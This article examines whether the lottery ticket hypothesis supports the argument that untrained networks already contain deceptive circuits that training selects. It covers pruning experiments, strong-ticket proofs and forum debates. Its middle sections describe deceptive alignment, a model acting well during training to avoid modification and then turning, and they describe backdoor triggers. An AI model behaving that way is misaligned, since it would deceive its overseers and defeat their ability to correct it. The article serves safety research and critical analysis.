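# The lottery ticket hypothesis in arguments that training selects deceptive circuits

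## What the pruning experiments found and what inner misalignment means

The lottery ticket hypothesis is a claim about how artificial neural networks learn. Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed it in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* after they removed most of the connections from a trained image classifier, reset the remaining ones to their random starting values, and found that this fragment could learn the task again by itself. They compared such a fragment to a winning lottery ticket because a large random network contains many fragments, and a few happen to have starting values suited to learning the task.

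Frankle and Carbin wanted to know why large networks train so much more easily than small ones. Some writers on AI safety later used their work to argue that if training mostly finds and strengthens something useful that the randomly initialized network already contains, it could also find something harmful there, such as circuits for deceiving the people who run the training. The argument combines pruning experiments with a largely theoretical literature on how a trained system might come to pursue goals of its own.

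### Weights, masks and training

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers arriving from the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The weights determine what the network computes. Before training, a program sets each weight at random, typically by drawing it from a bell curve centred on zero. These starting values are the network's initialization, a word that also refers to the moment when they are set.

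Gradient descent turns the random network into a useful one. It measures the error on some examples, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this process, often many thousands of times. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, uses a random batch of examples at each step. The method is local, in that each step follows the slope at the current weights, so it cannot jump to a distant and better set of weights.

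A subnetwork is what remains of a network when some of its weights are set to zero. The mask m is a list with a one for each weight that is kept and a zero for each weight that is removed. If θ is the list of all the weights, the subnetwork computes f(x; m ⊙ θ), where x is the input and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. A network with N weights has 2^N possible masks, and each weight is kept in half of them, so subnetworks overlap heavily and are not separate compartments.

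### The pruning procedure and its results

Pruning, the deletion of weights from a trained network, was an old technique by 2018. Engineers could often remove more than 90% of the weights without losing accuracy. The small networks left over could clearly represent the solution, yet most researchers believed that they were hard to train from scratch. Frankle and Carbin added one step to the standard recipe, the return to the starting values. The version that worked best for them runs as follows:

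1. Initialize a network at random and save the starting values, θ₀.
2. Train it.
3. Delete the weights that are now smallest in magnitude. On their small digit classifier this meant about a fifth of the surviving weights each time.
4. Return every surviving weight to its value in θ₀.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is as small as desired.
6. Train the final subnetwork and compare it with the full network, and also with a copy that has the same mask but fresh random weights.

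If only the pattern of connections mattered, the pruned network would do just as well with fresh random weights as with its original starting weights.

Frankle and Carbin's smallest demonstration used XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two units between input and output are enough to represent it, but randomly initialized networks of that size reached a perfect fit in only 17.6% of 1,000 runs, compared with 92.9% for networks with ten such units. Frankle and Carbin then pruned the ten-unit networks to two units, restored the starting values, and trained them again. Of the networks that had reached a perfect fit with ten units, 84.9% also reached one after pruning.

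The better-known results come from a network with about 266,000 weights trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With 21.1% of the weights left, the winning ticket learned faster than the full network and reached higher accuracy on test images. With 3.6% left, fewer than 10,000 weights, it still performed about as well as the full network. When each round prunes a fifth of the remaining weights, it takes about seven rounds of training and pruning to reach 21.1% and about fifteen to reach 3.6%. Reinitialized copies learned more slowly and ended up less accurate.

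These were tiny networks even in 2018, and the effect was less reliable on the deeper ones in the same paper. On VGG-19, an image network with 20 million weights, the procedure found no winning tickets at the usual learning rate (the size of each training step), and the pruned networks did no better than reinitialized ones. Frankle and Carbin recovered the effect by starting with very small steps and increasing them over the first 10,000 iterations. For another network, ResNet-18, they found no settings that worked at the original learning rate. Liu and colleagues had reported that VGG-19 can lose up to 80% of its weights and still train well from new random values. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this and suggested that a lucky initialization matters only under heavier pruning. In his doctoral thesis, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle (2023) concluded that such subnetworks exist from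 initialization only in small-scale settings, and that in large-scale settings they exist from a point within the first 5% of training.

Frankle and Carbin found that weights in the MNIST network's winning ticket moved further during training than the others did, so the winning weights did not simply start close to their final values. They suggested that tickets might be a natural part of how networks learn, or that the finding might be partly an artefact, since a procedure that keeps the largest final weights will favour weights that grew. The tickets still beat the reinitialized copies after random noise three times the spread of the original initialization was added to their starting values. When Frankle and Carbin deleted the smallest weights before any training, the result was worse than reinitialization, so the size of the starting weights alone does not identify a winner.

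The mask also carries information about the task. Frankle and Carbin acknowledged that they found tickets "through heavy use of training data" and suspected that the pattern of surviving connections is partly tailored to the problem. A winning ticket has the weights it had at initialization, but nobody could have identified it without first training the whole network.

### Three claims under one name

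The lottery ticket hypothesis proper is about trainability. It holds that a randomly initialized dense network, one with all its connections in place, contains a subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy when trained alone for no more steps. Suppose the full network starts from weights θ₀ and reaches accuracy a after j steps. The hypothesis is that some mask m keeps only a small share of the weights and lets f(x; m ⊙ θ₀) reach at least accuracy a within j steps of training. Such a subnetwork is called a winning ticket.

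The lottery ticket conjecture is about ordinary training of the whole, unpruned network. Frankle and Carbin wrote that "SGD seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights." They presented this as an untested conjecture and repeated in their discussion that they "do not empirically show" it. They trained each ticket after removing the rest of the network, so their experiments could hardly have shown how the same weights behave while the rest is still attached.

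The strong lottery ticket hypothesis drops weight training altogether. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, proposed that in a large enough random network "there exists a subnetwork that achieves competitive accuracy" with every weight left at its random value. They compare the subnetwork with a trained network that has the same number of weights, whereas Frankle and Carbin compared theirs with the full network. A mask that raises an untrained network's accuracy well above chance is called a supermask. Recent work calls Frankle and Carbin's tickets "weak" and these untrained ones "strong". Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, regard the existence of strong tickets as mathematically proven and finding them as the difficult part.

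Each of these claims could be true while another is false:

| True | False | How that could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Conjecture | A fragment could learn the task alone, but in ordinary training all the weights shift together and the solution spreads over the whole network. |
| Conjecture | Strong hypothesis | Training concentrates on a well-placed fragment, which is useless until its weights have moved. No mask makes the untrained network accurate. |
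| Strong hypothesis | Conjecture | Some mask would make the random weights classify well, but ordinary training never isolates that fragment and builds its solution elsewhere. |

An argument that training will select something dangerous needs a claim about what training selects, and only the conjecture, of the three claims, is of that kind. Showing that a subnetwork exists, or that it can be trained separately, does not show that training the full network selects it.

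People often merge the hypothesis with the conjecture. The confusion goes back to the first version of Frankle and Carbin's paper, where they worded the hypothesis itself as a causal claim, that "successful training depends on lucky random initialization of a smaller subcomponent"; they split off the conjecture only later. Alex Flint's 2021 review for AI safety readers, *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, distinguishes the two but deliberately uses "hypothesis" for the conjecture because most people already did. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) still includes the conjecture in the hypothesis, describing the full network as a search space in which training identifies the winning subnetworks. Frankle's own summary of the paper, in *A Retrospective for "Lessons Learned from The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis"* (2019), is more modest.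 He wrote that it showed that small image networks contain much smaller subnetworks able to reach full accuracy when trained from the start, and he made no claim there about what SGD selects.

### Circuits, mesa-optimizers and deceptive alignment

The safety argument is usually about circuits, which are groups of weights and units in a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as "a computational subgraph of a neural network", made up of features (the patterns a network detects) and the weights between them. It traces how detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue in a trained image network combine into a detector for dog heads. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) works at a finer grain, treating each nonzero weight as an edge, and uses pruning to isolate the circuit for each task.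 One such circuit, which closes a string in Python code, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Pruning can expose both subnetworks and circuits, but only a circuit has to perform its computation inside the working network. Any list of weights defines a subnetwork, even if it does nothing. Flint points out in *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that a subnetwork may do well on its own without any neuron in the full network expressing its output, because each neuron combines contributions from a vast number of overlapping subnetworks. A mask that produces good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a circuit for that behaviour was already operating in the full network.

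*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves is an optimizer, but a bottle cap is not, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything. Gradient descent is also an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights. When it produces a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" was coined as the opposite of "meta").

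A mesa-optimizer may pursue a different objective from the one used to train it, a mismatch called inner misalignment. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its objective may be to reach doors or to reach red things, and no amount of success in those mazes will show which.

In deceptive alignment, a misaligned model behaves well in training to preserve its own objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues illustrate this in *Deceptive Alignment*, part of the same work, with a robot on a grid. Training rewards the robot for going to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five rounds. Gradient descent can modify it only after rounds one and two. If the robot goes to B in the first round, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both of the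 first two rounds, it avoids modification and can reach B in the remaining three. A robot that knows the set-up and plans across all five rounds will therefore look perfectly trained until training ends.

Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's objective must extend across the updates that training makes to it. The model must understand that training is selecting it for some objective, and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to pass at some point. To meet the second condition, the model needs to know about the training process, and they describe it learning this mainly through training itself or from information it receives while running.

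"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses "mesa-optimizer" to mean a whole network that carries out an optimization process. It rejects the picture of a subagent inside the network, which the phrase "deceptive circuit" encourages. A deceptive circuit therefore has to mean the weights and units that would carry out the deceptive computation. Whether a random network could contain such a circuit in any meaningful sense is itself disputed.

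### Built during training, or there from the start

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a dangerous algorithm must be reachable by gradient descent as well as score well. Gradient descent takes small steps that reduce error, so it can arrive at an algorithm only through roughly continuous improvement. Search algorithms are complicated, and a large part of one may have to be in place before it helps at all, in which case training would not favor the early steps toward building it. This is an obstacle to mesa-optimizers, though Hubinger and colleagues think large and flexible models make it easier to overcome.

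If a working deceptive circuit were present at initialization, much of that obstacle would disappear, because training would only have to increase its influence, not assemble it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting the tasks a system trains on and limiting its access to information about the training objective, to prevent a mesa-optimizer from developing or from learning enough to deceive. These precautions would do less against a circuit that was complete from the start, though they would still change how well it scored against competing circuits.

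One interpretation, which can be called the selection reading, is that training mainly strengthens a ready-made candidate and weakens the rest, instead of building a solution step by step. A comment below Flint's review describes this as "a selection process rather than a construction process" and identifies it as the property that matters for inner alignment. The commenter's clearest example is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that starts with every possible program, including deceptive ones, and keeps those that fit the data. Biological evolution, by contrast, took a very long time to produce anything that pursued goals. Abram Demski's argument that deceptive circuits may already exist when training begins relies on neural networks being more like Solomonoff induction than evolution.

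Even if the conjecture is true, it only partly supports the selection reading. Frankle and Carbin wrote that SGD "seeks out and trains" a subset of the weights, so the process involves training as well as selection. Flint, who is sympathetic to the conjecture, stresses that a winning ticket is not already trained and that training changes it very significantly. Weights can be well placed to learn a computation without yet performing any part of it. If a deceptive planner existed only in that sense, training would still have to build it, and the problem of reachability would apply much as before.

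## The argument that untrained networks already contain deceptive circuits

### How safety writers stated the hypothesis

Much of the safety discussion took place on the online forum LessWrong, where the lottery ticket hypothesis circulated in a stronger form than the one Frankle and Carbin tested. According to the forum's wiki entry, *Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021), networks get most of their performance from subnetworks "already present at initialization that approximate the final policy", meaning the way the trained model responds to its inputs. On this account, training increases the weight on the winning ticket and reduces the weight on the rest of the network.

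The pruning experiments don't imply that untrained networks contain deceptive circuits or that training selects them. Before training, a winning ticket need not behave anything like the trained network. The claim about selection is a version of the untested conjecture that gradient descent finds and trains a winning ticket, but it leaves out the training of the ticket.

Evan Hubinger's wording two years earlier was more careful. In *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (2019), he described winning tickets as random subnetworks "already quite close to the final policy", at least in the sense that they respond unusually well to training. A subnetwork can be easy to train without already doing roughly the right thing, and it may do nothing useful yet. Alex Flint's review, *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, quotes another synopsis from the forum, in which one subnetwork is "already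 decent at the task" and training reinforces it while dampening the others. The original experiments do not imply that synopsis, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Daniel Filan seem to have agreed on this when they debated it.

Hubinger used the hypothesis to explain double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as classical statistics predicts, but falls again once the model is well past the size at which it can fit every training example. The error peaks near that size, called the interpolation threshold. Hubinger guessed that a network at the threshold has to use all its capacity to fit the data, including the parts of the network that started badly, while a larger network has capacity to spare, so SGD can concentrate on the winning tickets and ignore the rest.

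He called this speculation. Rauno Arike pointed out in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) that the explanation needs the conjecture, not just the hypothesis. *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* accepts the pruning results but treats the lottery analogy as a misleading explanation of why large networks train well. It proposes instead that extra weights give gradient descent extra dimensions in which to escape.

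Hubinger was interested in double descent because of its bearing on alignment. Past the interpolation threshold, many different models fit the training data perfectly, so the outcome depends on which of them SGD tends to reach. He thought a tendency toward simple and fast models could favour mesa-optimizers, and possibly deceptive ones. Abram Demski's argument also concerns models that fit the training data equally well.

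### Two training regimes and one random network

Abram Demski (2021), in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, argued that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis seem to imply that deceptive circuits exist in a network before training starts. He listed this among the post's "contentious claims". The argument compares two ways of training the same randomly initialized network:

1. Developers train the network under some actual regime, T.
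2. A clever enough designer could construct a different regime, T′, that makes the network do nearly or exactly the same thing on T's examples but behave malignly on some others.
3. By lottery-ticket reasoning, the ticket that allows T′ to work is already present in the network when the developers train it on T.
4. Training on T has no reason to reject that ticket, since it performs well on T. Training on T may therefore find it fairly easily, and there may be a good chance that the finished network behaves as if T′ had produced it.

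Suppose T consists of photographs of cats and dogs, and the network learns to tell them apart. T′ yields a classifier that labels all those photographs the same way as the first, but also labels any picture with a small yellow square in one corner "cat". No photograph in T has a yellow square, so testing on T cannot distinguish the two classifiers.

Premise 2 has good support. When Demski wrote the post, he had heard of research on such regimes but had not found it, and the writer Gwern then directed him to work on backdoor attacks. In these attacks, a form of data poisoning, someone tampers with a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. They show that networks can learn hidden conditional behaviour when the training data contain it, but they are not direct evidence about what a network contains when the data lack it.

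Premises 1 to 3 are enough to support the claim that untrained networks already contain deceptive circuits. The argument that these circuits are dangerous depends on premise 4, which Demski put in parentheses and called only "plausible".

"Deceptive" also has a weaker meaning here than in Hubinger's account of deceptive alignment. Demski acknowledged this, writing that he often used the word for "lesser crimes". His argument appears in a discussion of the treacherous turn, in which a system seems aligned until an opportune moment and then changes its behaviour. He equated this with competently pursuing a different objective in a different context. The cat classifier barely meets even that definition. It has a hidden response, but it has no goals and no knowledge that it is being trained. To yield a deceptively aligned model, T′ would have to produce a planner that behaves well on T's examples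 because it has worked out that they are part of its training.

Training on T would therefore affect the two differently. The part of the classifier that responds to yellow squares does nothing on T's photographs, so success on T does not reinforce it. A deceptive planner uses its planning on every example to work out which answer its trainers want, so training on T could strengthen it. Elsewhere in the same post, Demski described how this could happen. If a model keeps its knowledge of the world separate from its knowledge of the goal, training can raise its score by improving the first without correcting the second. But such a model would also be far more complicated to find in a set of random weights than a response to a coloured square.

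Demski devised the argument to refute a specific form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which he did not identify, by showing that it led to a conclusion he thought "pretty silly". He did not think the existence of T′ alone was enough reason to expect a treacherous turn from training on T, but then wrote that he was now "not so sure". He had meant to work out which versions of the hypothesis have this implication, but left that out because the post was already long.

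His first reaction has merit. For every regime that teaches the classifier to answer "cat" to a yellow square, another would teach it to answer "dog", and a third would teach it to ignore the square. All three agree with T on every photograph in T. If that agreement were enough to give a ticket a good chance of winning, all three would have a good chance, as would the corresponding regimes for blue squares, red circles and every other mark missing from the photographs. They cannot all be likely, because many of them contradict each other. If training does not reject a ticket, we know only that the ticket could still win. Its chance of winning depends on how many other tickets also agree with T and on which of them SGD favours.

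### The target: proposals that start from an innocent network

If the argument works, it weakens safety proposals that depend on a "basin of corrigibility." A corrigible system accepts correction from the people responsible for it, and a basin of corrigibility is a region of possible models within which training keeps a model corrigible or makes it more so. Some researchers hoped to start training inside such a region and never leave it.

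The reasoning has the form of a proof by induction. The base case is that the network is not deceptive at initialization. The inductive step is that if the network is not deceptive after some number of training steps, the next step does not make it deceptive. If both hold, the trained network is not deceptive. Demski observed in the comments that most existing proposals focus on the inductive step and offer little for the base case, perhaps on the assumption that random weights will at least not be actively deceptive. His argument challenges that assumption.

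To clarify the difficulty, Demski proposed the "ensemble learning hypothesis", on which a big network is in effect a large collection of hypotheses and learning is a search through them for a good one. He claimed only "some similarity" between this and lottery-ticket thinking. If it is right, a network that can learn either deceptive or honest behaviour must be big enough to represent both as hypotheses within its random initialization. A training method that works only when no deception is present then could not be used even at the start of training. Demski called this argument "obviously a bit sloppy".

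In July 2020, Kokotajlo asked whether lottery tickets explain why bigger networks do better, since a bigger network holds more tickets for training to search through. According to Arike's summary, Demski thought at the time that the answer depended on whether the tickets follow a bell curve or have a long tail of exceptional ones. Another commenter noted that the number of tickets grows exponentially with model size. If tickets are finished hypotheses, the ensemble picture therefore implies that a larger network starts with many more good ones and many more bad ones.

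An observer of the discussion doubted that deceptive tickets would rule out basins. The observer took Demski's argument to show only that the network cannot leave the deceptive region once training has given the deceptive ticket enough influence. Hubinger had often made a similar point about models that become deceptive, and it is the usual reason for wanting a buffer between the model and that region. Even a network that contains a deceptive ticket could still start outside the region. Demski replied that a proposal still has to show that the network would start there, because getting it to start in a good basin is one of the two things the proposal has to do.

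### Selection and construction

This argument depends on whether the selection reading is right. The commenter under Flint's review who contrasted selection with construction was defending John Wentworth's version of the hypothesis, in which training selects among linear approximations of the network and subnetworks hardly matter. The comment describes a family of selection hypotheses that differ in what they count as a ticket: a subnetwork, a linear approximation or, in Solomonoff induction, a computer program.

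Demski's premises hold most clearly in Solomonoff induction, which gives every program of length ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ) and then discards programs whose predictions are wrong. If an honest program g and a treacherous program h agree on everything in T, and h is k bits longer than g, then h starts with 2^(−k) times the weight of g. That ratio stays the same after any amount of data from T, because the two programs make the same predictions on it. If k is 10, the ratio is about one in a thousand.

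In this setting, the complete treacherous program is present from the start, and training on T cannot remove it. Its chance of being selected depends on k and on how many other programs resemble it. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (Demski, 2021) raises the possibility that k is small, since a relatively short string of added code might turn any program into a treacherous variant. Even so, the calculation gives the honest program more weight than any single longer treacherous variant. Such variants could match its weight only if there were many of them, and the premises listed above do not establish that there are.

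Evolution had no complete goal-directed organism to select at the outset, so it had to build one through intermediate forms that could each survive. If SGD works the same way, the base case of a basin argument is probably safe and the danger lies in the later steps. Developers might also notice a deceptive planner while it was still half-built. SGD might instead do some of both, selecting simple features that the random weights happen to provide and building everything else from them. This would support Demski's argument only if SGD selected deceptive planning rather than building it.

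### Whether T′ finds the ticket or makes it

A commenter on *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* suggested that the ticket behind T′ might not be deceptive initially and might become so only through T′. The commenter compared this to brainwashing. Perhaps someone could brainwash you to turn murderous when you hear a certain codeword and act completely normally otherwise. The "ticket" that makes this possible is already inside you, but it is simply you, and you won't react to the codeword because nobody has brainwashed you.

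Demski agreed that this seemed "in line with the original lottery ticket hypothesis" and would "alleviate the concern", but he thought it was less consistent with Wentworth's version. This is a large concession because the original hypothesis is the version that the pruning experiments support.

To state the objection in the notation for subnetworks, let m be the mask of the ticket that lets T′ work, so that the ticket starts with the weights m ⊙ θ₀ under either regime. Under T′, examples with yellow squares push the weights toward answering "cat" whenever a square appears. T contains no such examples, so the same ticket ends up with different weights. Premise 3 is then true in the sense that m ⊙ θ₀ exists under T. Premise 4 fails because the subnetwork that performs well on T and badly elsewhere is the ticket after training on T′, which does not arise during training on T.

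Later experiments make this reading more likely. Flint's review describes work by Morcos and colleagues, who found winning tickets by training on one dataset and then trained them on another. The tickets kept their advantage on the new dataset, and also under a different optimizer. Arike adds work by Chen and colleagues, who stretched or squeezed a winning ticket from one image network to fit a deeper or shallower network of the same family, with nearly the same performance. He concludes that whatever makes winning tickets special seems not to be tied to one task, dataset or architecture. If so, a ticket that lets T′ work may just be a good starting point that would serve T equally well, and may contain nothing specific to yellow squares. These experiments used image classifiers, so they don't directly test tickets for planning or deception, but they do count against the idea that each behaviour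 a network could learn already has its own ticket.

### Outnumbered tickets and faint ones

The same commenter also suggested, in response to premise 4, that perhaps the deceptive ticket is there from the beginning and scores as well as the rest, but benign tickets outnumber it, so the network as a whole behaves well.

Whether this helps depends on how the tickets combine. Suppose one ticket in a thousand is treacherous and all of them score perfectly on T. If the network's output is something like a vote, the benign tickets determine what happens when a yellow square appears, and the treacherous one has no visible effect. If training instead picks a single ticket at random from those with perfect scores, the treacherous one is picked in one of every thousand training runs on average. Kokotajlo's summary of the worry, which Flint quotes, assumes a random pick of this kind, but it also assumes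 that high-scoring deceptive agents outnumber high-scoring aligned ones.

Demski accepted that outnumbering could be "a potentially fine way to address the base-case", provided the mathematics worked out for the particular basin argument. But if a method for avoiding deception works only when no deception is present, even an outvoted deceptive ticket violates its assumptions. This is a fair objection to the claim that the network starts with nothing deceptive in it, but it doesn't apply to a proposal that requires only that no deceptive ticket has much influence at the start.

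The commenter who had doubted that deceptive tickets rule out basins also questioned whether early deception would be strong enough for SGD to reinforce. People usually expect SGD to make a deceptive model more deceptive because its deception already keeps its error low, so becoming less deceptive would raise the error. This reasoning applies only to a model that already deceives fairly well. A faint tendency to deceive does not keep the error low, and some small change to the weights will probably reduce the error without strengthening the tendency, and may even weaken it. The commenter compared this to friends who lie so badly that lying never benefits them, even when they want to lie. On this view, the ensemble learning hypothesis poses no problem, because nothing explains why deception would dominate at the start.

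Demski agreed, adding that training methods will differ in how much deception they can tolerate and that a basin argument has to account for this. The dispute had moved away from the original claim and was now about how strong a deceptive hypothesis would have to be before training reinforced it, since its presence somewhere in the network was no longer treated as decisive. No one in the discussion had a measurement of that for a random network, or a way to make one.

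### In what sense a network contains a deceiver

Critics of the argument also objected to the word "contains". If we view a rock as a giant mixture of computations, some of them surely implement deceptive agents. The rock then contains deceivers in the same sense, but that gives us no reason to worry about rocks. The deceptive computation comes mostly from the observer's choice of which parts of the rock to read and how to read them.

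The same objection applies to masks. When a search over masks finds a subnetwork with a striking ability, part of that ability may come from the search, because a mask can hold a lot of information. Specifying which 3.6% of the weights to keep in Frankle and Carbin's MNIST network can take around 60,000 bits, or more than seven kilobytes, which is enough for a short computer program. This matters especially for deceptive alignment, which requires a model to know something about its own training. Random weights carry no information about the training process, so if some mask made an untrained network act on such knowledge, the knowledge would have to come from the choice of mask.

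A network does differ from a rock in one important way: gradient descent acts on it. If some unit in the intact network already responded to the right thing, or if a simple combination of units did, gradient descent could quickly give that signal more influence over the output. So the useful question is whether training could make use of what the network contains. Several different claims can hide behind the statement that a network contains something that does X, where X is the behaviour that T′ produces:

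1. The network could learn to do X under T′.
2. Some subnetwork could learn to do X under T′ by itself.
3. Some subnetwork does X without any training, once we remove everything around it.
4. Something in the intact network already does X, or does enough of it for training on T to strengthen it.

Backdoor attacks support the first claim for simple kinds of X. If the lottery ticket hypothesis holds for T′, the second claim follows from the first. The third requires something like the strong hypothesis, applied to deceptive behaviour as well as image classification. The base-case objection needs the fourth. Demski's third premise, that the ticket which allows T′ to work is "already present", is reasonable if it means the second claim and alarming if it means the fourth, and his wording fits both. The argument has moved from "could learn to do X" to "contains something that does X" without any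 new evidence.

The step from the third claim to the fourth is no easier to justify. Arike reports Wentworth's objection to the conjecture, using the example of a subnetwork that would recognize dogs if the rest of the network were removed. While the other connections are in place, they change what the subnetwork's units compute, and no unit responds to dogs. SGD therefore does not strengthen those units for recognizing dogs. The same applies to a subnetwork that would scheme if the rest of the network were removed.

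### The same worry without lottery tickets

Later in 2021 Demski restated his concern without mentioning tickets. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* starts by observing that a rich space of hypotheses contains malign mesa-optimizers, even if they are only a small fraction of it. A powerful search returns only the few hypotheses that score very well. Some malign ones will score very well, so there is some chance it returns one of them.

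In this version, the space is everything the search could return, which for a neural network means everything it could compute with any weights it might reach. The argument applies whether a malign model exists at initialization or SGD assembles it over a million steps. The objections about brainwashing, faint tendencies and rocks don't apply to it. But the conclusion is only that the search has some chance of returning a malign model, with no indication of how large that chance is.

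Demski would not have regarded this as a weakness, because he thought the core problem was the lack of any strong argument that malign mesa-optimizers will not appear. He complained that other researchers spent their effort on blocking particular stories about how they might appear, when those stories were "merely illustrative". By that standard, someone who refutes the argument from T and T′ has ruled out one example and must still show that malign mesa-optimizers will not appear.

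But the restatement no longer challenges the base case, because training can start from a harmless network even if a malign model exists elsewhere in the space of possible weights. Someone who hopes to train inside a basin of corrigibility can accept every step of the *Prospectus* argument and reply that the task is to keep the search away from that part of the space. To show that this task is hopeless from the first step, Demski would need the stronger claim that the random network already contains a deceiver that training can use.

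## Whether untrained networks contain subnetworks that already work

Demski's stronger claim is that the random network contains a deceiver and that training can use it. Experiments and proofs published since 2019 bear on the first part. They show that large random networks contain subnetworks that perform well before any training.

### How researchers found the masks

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found such subnetworks while studying why Frankle and Carbin's procedure works. They trained a digit classifier, noted which weights ended up largest, then returned those weights to their original random values and set the rest to zero. Without retraining, the resulting subnetwork classified nearly 40% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with about 10% for the full untrained network, which performs at chance.

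A stricter rule kept a weight only if its trained value was large and had the same sign as its starting value. This raised accuracy to 79.3% on MNIST and 24.0% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Zhou and colleagues reached the better-known figures, 86.3% and 41.0%, by also replacing each starting weight with a constant of the same sign, so that the weights in a layer no longer differed in size. For comparison, a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, gets about 88% on MNIST.

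These rules use the trained values, so they can only be applied after training. Zhou and colleagues also learned masks directly. They froze the random weights and gave each one a probability of staying in the network. On every pass they sampled a mask from these probabilities, and SGD adjusted the probabilities to lower the error. The learned masks reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10. Scaling up the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones raised this to 97.8% and 76.3%, close to the 97.7% and 78.3% that the same networks reached with trained weights.

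Ramanujan and colleagues replaced the random draws with edge-popup, which gives each frozen weight a score, trains the scores with SGD, and keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer. A weight outside the mask can rise in score and return if including it would have lowered the error. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they kept 30% of the weights in a random Wide ResNet-50 and got 73.3% accuracy. That matches a trained ResNet-34, which has slightly more weights than the subnetwork, but a trained Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1%. The random weights behind the 73.3% result differed only in sign within each layer. With weights drawn from a bell curve, accuracy was about 68%.

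In *Multi-Prize Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura (2021) proved that a large enough random network contains several subnetworks that match a trained target network, need no training, and tolerate extreme rounding, such as reducing every weight to one of two values. The paper calls these three properties "prizes". One of its subnetworks, with both weights and internal signals rounded in this way, reached 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a record for such networks at the time.

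### Why a large random network can imitate a smaller one

Ramanujan and colleagues gave an informal reason to expect untrained networks to contain subnetworks that already work. If each of a network's S subnetworks has a tiny chance q of being good enough, the chance that all of them fail is about (1 − q)^S. This chance shrinks as the network gets wider, because S grows very quickly. The argument treats the subnetworks as independent, although they share most of their weights.

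*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof that an untrained network can contain a subnetwork that already works. The proof starts with a target network that does the task. For each weight in the target, it finds a connection in the random network that happens to have nearly the same value, and a mask removes the other connections. Close matches are rare, so the random network has to be very wide.

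Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, greatly reduced the required width by adding several random numbers together instead of looking for a single good one. Suppose the target weight is 0.37, so the connection should turn an input x into 0.37x. The random network offers ten routes between the same two points, and they multiply x by these amounts:

0.81, −0.62, 0.24, −0.93, 0.55, −0.17, 0.68, −0.39, 0.08, −0.46

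The mask opens or closes each route, and the outputs of the open routes add up. The closest single route, 0.24, misses the target by 0.13. But ten routes have 2^10 = 1,024 subsets, whose sums range from −2.57 to 2.36 and are about 0.005 apart on average. One subset matches the target, since 0.68 − 0.39 + 0.08 = 0.37.

Each additional route doubles the number of subsets. Coming within ε of a target weight takes about 1/ε random numbers if only one can be picked, but only a multiple of log(1/ε) if a subset can be added together. George Lueker proved the logarithmic bound in 1998 for the random subset-sum problem, which asks how closely a subset of random numbers can add up to a given total.

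Real units add a complication, because the usual type, the ReLU, passes positive signals and blocks negative ones. Pensia and colleagues handle the two cases separately, using the identity wx = σ(wx) − σ(−wx), where σ(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each layer of the target then takes two layers of the random network, so the random network must be twice as deep.

Ignoring constants and the dependence on ε, Malach and colleagues' bound requires about 10^17 units per layer for a target with ten layers of 1,000 units, while Pensia and colleagues' bound requires about 9,000. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata independently obtained a bound between these two in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (2020).

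Pensia and colleagues also tried the construction on a digit classifier with 397,000 trained weights. They replaced each weight with the best subset of about 21 random numbers and kept the original accuracy of 97.19%. Finding the subsets took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extends the proofs to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. It first proves the result for attention, the part of a transformer that relates different positions in the input to each other. Attention multiplies two weight matrices, called the query and the key, so the two random matrices can serve as two layers and the construction needs no extra depth. The paper also extends the proof to whole transformers, but without the normalization layers that language models normally include.

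They also ran edge-popup on three sizes of GPT-2, an early language model. When they enlarged the random query and key weights as their theory suggested, the untrained subnetworks came closer to the performance of trained models. According to *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021), earlier studies of language models had found subnetworks early in training, but not at initialization, that could be trained to perform as well as the full network.

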